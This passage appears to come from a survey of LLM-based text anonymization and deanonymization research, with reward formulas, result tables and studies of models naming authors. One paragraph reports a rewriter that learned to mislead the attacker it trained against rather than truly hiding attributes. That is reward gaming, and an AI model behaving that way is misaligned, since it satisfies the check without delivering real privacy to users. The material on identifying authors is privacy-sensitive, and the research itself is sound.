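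A frozen copy of the model serves as both attacker and judge. For each comment, the rewriter produces eight versions. If the comment has n attributes to hide, and the attacker still makes a confident guess about n′ of them with average confidence c, the privacy score of a version is

r_p = 0.7 (1 − n′/n) + 0.3 (1 − c).

The judge's average rating for readability, meaning and absence of invented content is r_u, and the total reward is

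R = 0.9 r_p + 0.1 r_u.

A version instead gets a reward of −1 if r_u is below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original. Training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely and keeps the model close to its starting point.

The reward gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and faithfulness a weight of 0.1. Suppose a comment has four attributes to hide. One version leaves two of them exposed, with an average confidence of 0.7, and is rated 0.8 for faithfulness. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48. Another version leaves only one exposed, with the same confidence, but is rated 0.6. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.615 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.61. Training therefore pushes the rewriter towards the less faithful version, and only the minimum faithfulness rating of 0.55 stops it from going much further.

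The attacker's guesses count against a rewrite whether they are right or wrong. If only correct guesses counted, a model could earn the reward by misleading the attacker, which is how systems end up with attribute inversion. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a model with a reward that counted only correct guesses. On harder comments, a stronger attacker was then right 43.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the normal reward. They explain that the model had learned to reword clues just enough to fool the attacker it trained with. Its rewrites were also rated more useful (0.84 against 0.77), so part of the difference may come from gentler editing.

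They tested GRASP on 723 SynthPAI comments and on 500 harder texts that reveal the author only through context. The attacker, Zhipu's GLM-5, guessed each author's age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. GLM-5 also rated how much of the meaning each rewrite kept. GRASP can keep revising its own output, so the table gives its results both at its best balance of privacy and usefulness and at its most private.

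| Text | Attacker's accuracy, main set | Meaning kept, main set | Attacker's accuracy, harder set | Meaning kept, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Automatic redaction of names and similar details | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Dipper, a plain paraphraser | 53.8% | 0.85 | 70.7% | 0.89 |
| Attacker in the loop, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
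| SEAL, most private | 24.4% | 0.47 | 36.9% | 0.45 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

Greater privacy came with a loss of meaning in almost every row. GRASP clearly beat SEAL on the main set, keeping more of the meaning at a similar level of privacy, but the two nearly tied on the harder texts. On those texts, the loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than GRASP on the paper's combined score, which is privacy gained minus usefulness lost.

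The results again differed widely between attributes, which the average does not show. At its most private on the main set, GRASP lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 5.0% on location, but only from 56.1% to 53.6% on income. Gender accuracy fell from 88.3% to 25.0%. Random guessing between two genders would score about 50%, so GLM-5 must often have withheld a guess or picked the wrong gender, unless very few comments had a gender label. Consistently wrong guesses would be attribute inversion, which the average counts as extra privacy. On the harder set, gender accuracy fell from 100% to 50.0%, the level expected when gender is hidden.

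GRASP's practical advantage is that the text never leaves the user's computer, but each round takes about 14 seconds, compared with 3 to 6 seconds for the commercial models.

### What paraphrasing achieves on real authors

Dipper, which was not designed to anonymize text, lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 7 to 8 points. In that test, the attacker guessed the traits of invented people from their comments. Most of the evidence about real authors instead concerns identifying them by name.

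Claude Fable 5.2 named 55% of the reviewers from the original text of the unpublished 2020 conference reviews. Desai and colleagues did not rewrite those reviews. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite five other collections twice each, with instructions to hide the style, which goes beyond plain paraphrasing. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon, but not Fable 5.2, to name the authors.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
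|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews by six people | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Published peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Research papers (any co-author) | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| Short stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting protected authors least when the texts were research papers or stories. For papers, the experiment with keywords and abstracts suggests that the topic and argument already point to the people who work on them. Well-known authors also gained little from rewriting, which does not change what a model has already learned about them. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 had rated the author as very familiar. It named the author correctly for 32 of these from the originals and for 27.5 on average from the rewrites. On the 2020 reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy ranged from zero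 for unfamiliar reviewers to 76% for the most familiar ones.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, compared plain paraphrasing with guided rewriting, in which the instructions name the features that revealed the author. They took these features from their attacker, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that compares news articles with earlier articles by known journalists. In one test, the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article, and half of the articles were by other people. Its F1 score was 0.827 on the originals, 0.762 after plain paraphrasing and 0.561 after guided rewriting. Random guessing would score 0.5, so plain paraphrasing left the attacker with about four fifths of its advantage over guessing.

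In the other test, the agent had to find the author on its own, and its top three guesses included the right name for 15.6% of the original texts. Plain paraphrasing lowered this to 3.5% and guided rewriting to 1.2%. Paraphrasing did much more against a broad search than against an attacker who already suspected someone, such as an employer with a short list of suspects.

Both tests favored guided rewriting because they evaluated the rewrites with the same attacker whose reasons had guided them. Zhang and Zhang used only embedding similarity to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and that measure had barely separated good systems from bad ones in the earlier comparisons of style transfer.

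Khan and colleagues also wrote instructions based on a description of the author's style, covering sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. They compared these with a request for a neutral style that left out the description, and with a plain request to paraphrase. The attacker had learned to recognise nine reviewers or ten bloggers from their original texts.

| Instruction to the rewriter | Reviews: attacker's F1 | Reviews: similarity to original | Blogs: attacker's F1 | Blogs: similarity to original |
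|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 76.8 | 1.00 | 66.5 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 29.4 | 0.79 | 36.6 | 0.75 |
| Use a neutral style | 22.6 | 0.75 | 24.1 | 0.69 |
| Hide the features described | 20.8 | 0.71 | 26.0 | 0.70 |

Plain paraphrasing achieved most of the reduction. Compared with asking for a neutral style, the description of the author gave two points more protection on the reviews and two points less on the blogs. Khan and colleagues write that plain paraphrasing caused the largest loss of usefulness, but their figures support this only for fluency. The paraphrases were the most similar to the originals and lost the fewest rare, informative words.

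The choice of language model mattered more than the description. With a different small model, the same method left the attacker's F1 at 47.9 on the reviews and 49.5 on the blogs, because that model stayed much closer to the original wording. Hiding the tone can also change what the author said. In one example, a blogger mentioned reading an article "on human stupidity", and the rewrite changed this to a piece "about human behavior patterns".

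Paraphrasing looks far stronger in this experiment than in the first test by Zhang and Zhang. One likely reason is that the attacker in the table was not trained on any paraphrases, while the agent based on GPT-4.1 did not rely on a classifier trained on these authors' original texts. The authors, genres and rewriting models also differed, so the experiments can't confirm this explanation.

### Many posts, and attackers who adapt

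People rarely publish just one text under a pseudonym. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* tests rewriting against an attacker who pools an account's posts. Its system, AAST, writes several versions of each post and picks the combination that makes the account's posts as a group look more like those of other accounts. The attacker compares one set of rewritten posts with other sets and ranks 250 accounts by similarity.

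With one Reddit post per set, the right account was among the attacker's top eight in 2.9% of cases, no better than guessing (8 out of 250 is 3.2%). With 16 blog posts per set, the figure was 61.4%, compared with 94.0% for an older rewriting program that treats each post separately. Choosing the posts together clearly helps, but testing one rewritten post would not have warned a user of the remaining risk. Most of the studies above test one text at a time, so their figures may understate the risk to anyone who posts regularly.

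The studies also differ in how closely they follow the test described in the previous section.

| Study | Attacker adapted to the rewriting | Second task on the rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | No | No, a language model rates the texts |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | No | No, a language model rates the texts |
| Desai and colleagues | No | None in the results |
| Zhang and Zhang | No | No, embedding similarity |
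| Khan and colleagues | Yes, in an additional check | No, similarity and fluency |
| AAST | Partly, since it compares rewritten texts with each other | Only whether a classifier still finds the same sentiment |

Khan and colleagues' attacker reached an F1 of 35 on the reviews with retraining and 20.8 without it. The other tests don't show how much retraining would help a similar attacker. A general language model could adapt without retraining if its prompt explained that a program had rewritten the text and included a few examples of the program's output, but none of these tests used such a prompt.

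### The language model's style as a hiding place

Language models also affect how people write when they aren't trying to hide who they are. Sourati and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting by language models makes people's styles less varied and amplifies the traits of dominant groups. The loss of variety could help privacy, because language models may be producing, as a side effect, a common style like the ones researchers once built by pooling the styles of several groups.

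A common style can hide people even if it is the dominant group's, because an attacker learns nothing from a style that everyone shares. But rewriting may only move people part of the way toward that style. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of the texts by one group and 5% of those by the dominant group. A rewriter that lowers the first figure to 10% and leaves the second alone has removed most of the difference, but the phrase still doubles the odds that its author belongs to the first group. Speakers of a minority dialect also have to give up more of their own way of writing than people who already write like the model.

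An attacker may also recognise the language model's style. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on documents in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 identified the prose as a machine's in 81% of these documents and the ideas as a person's in 99%, and it classified none of the fully human documents as AI writing. A capable attacker would probably notice that a post had been rewritten this way and concentrate on its ideas.

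Writing in a recognizable AI style is less likely to give an author away when many other people write the same way. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 published peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models that Desai and colleagues tested could name the author of only 1 to 4% of those. Some of the reviewers may have let a model supply the opinions as well as the prose, which would also make them hard to identify. Pangram flagged only about 2% of the Reddit comments, so a comment in a language model's prose would blend in with far fewer others.
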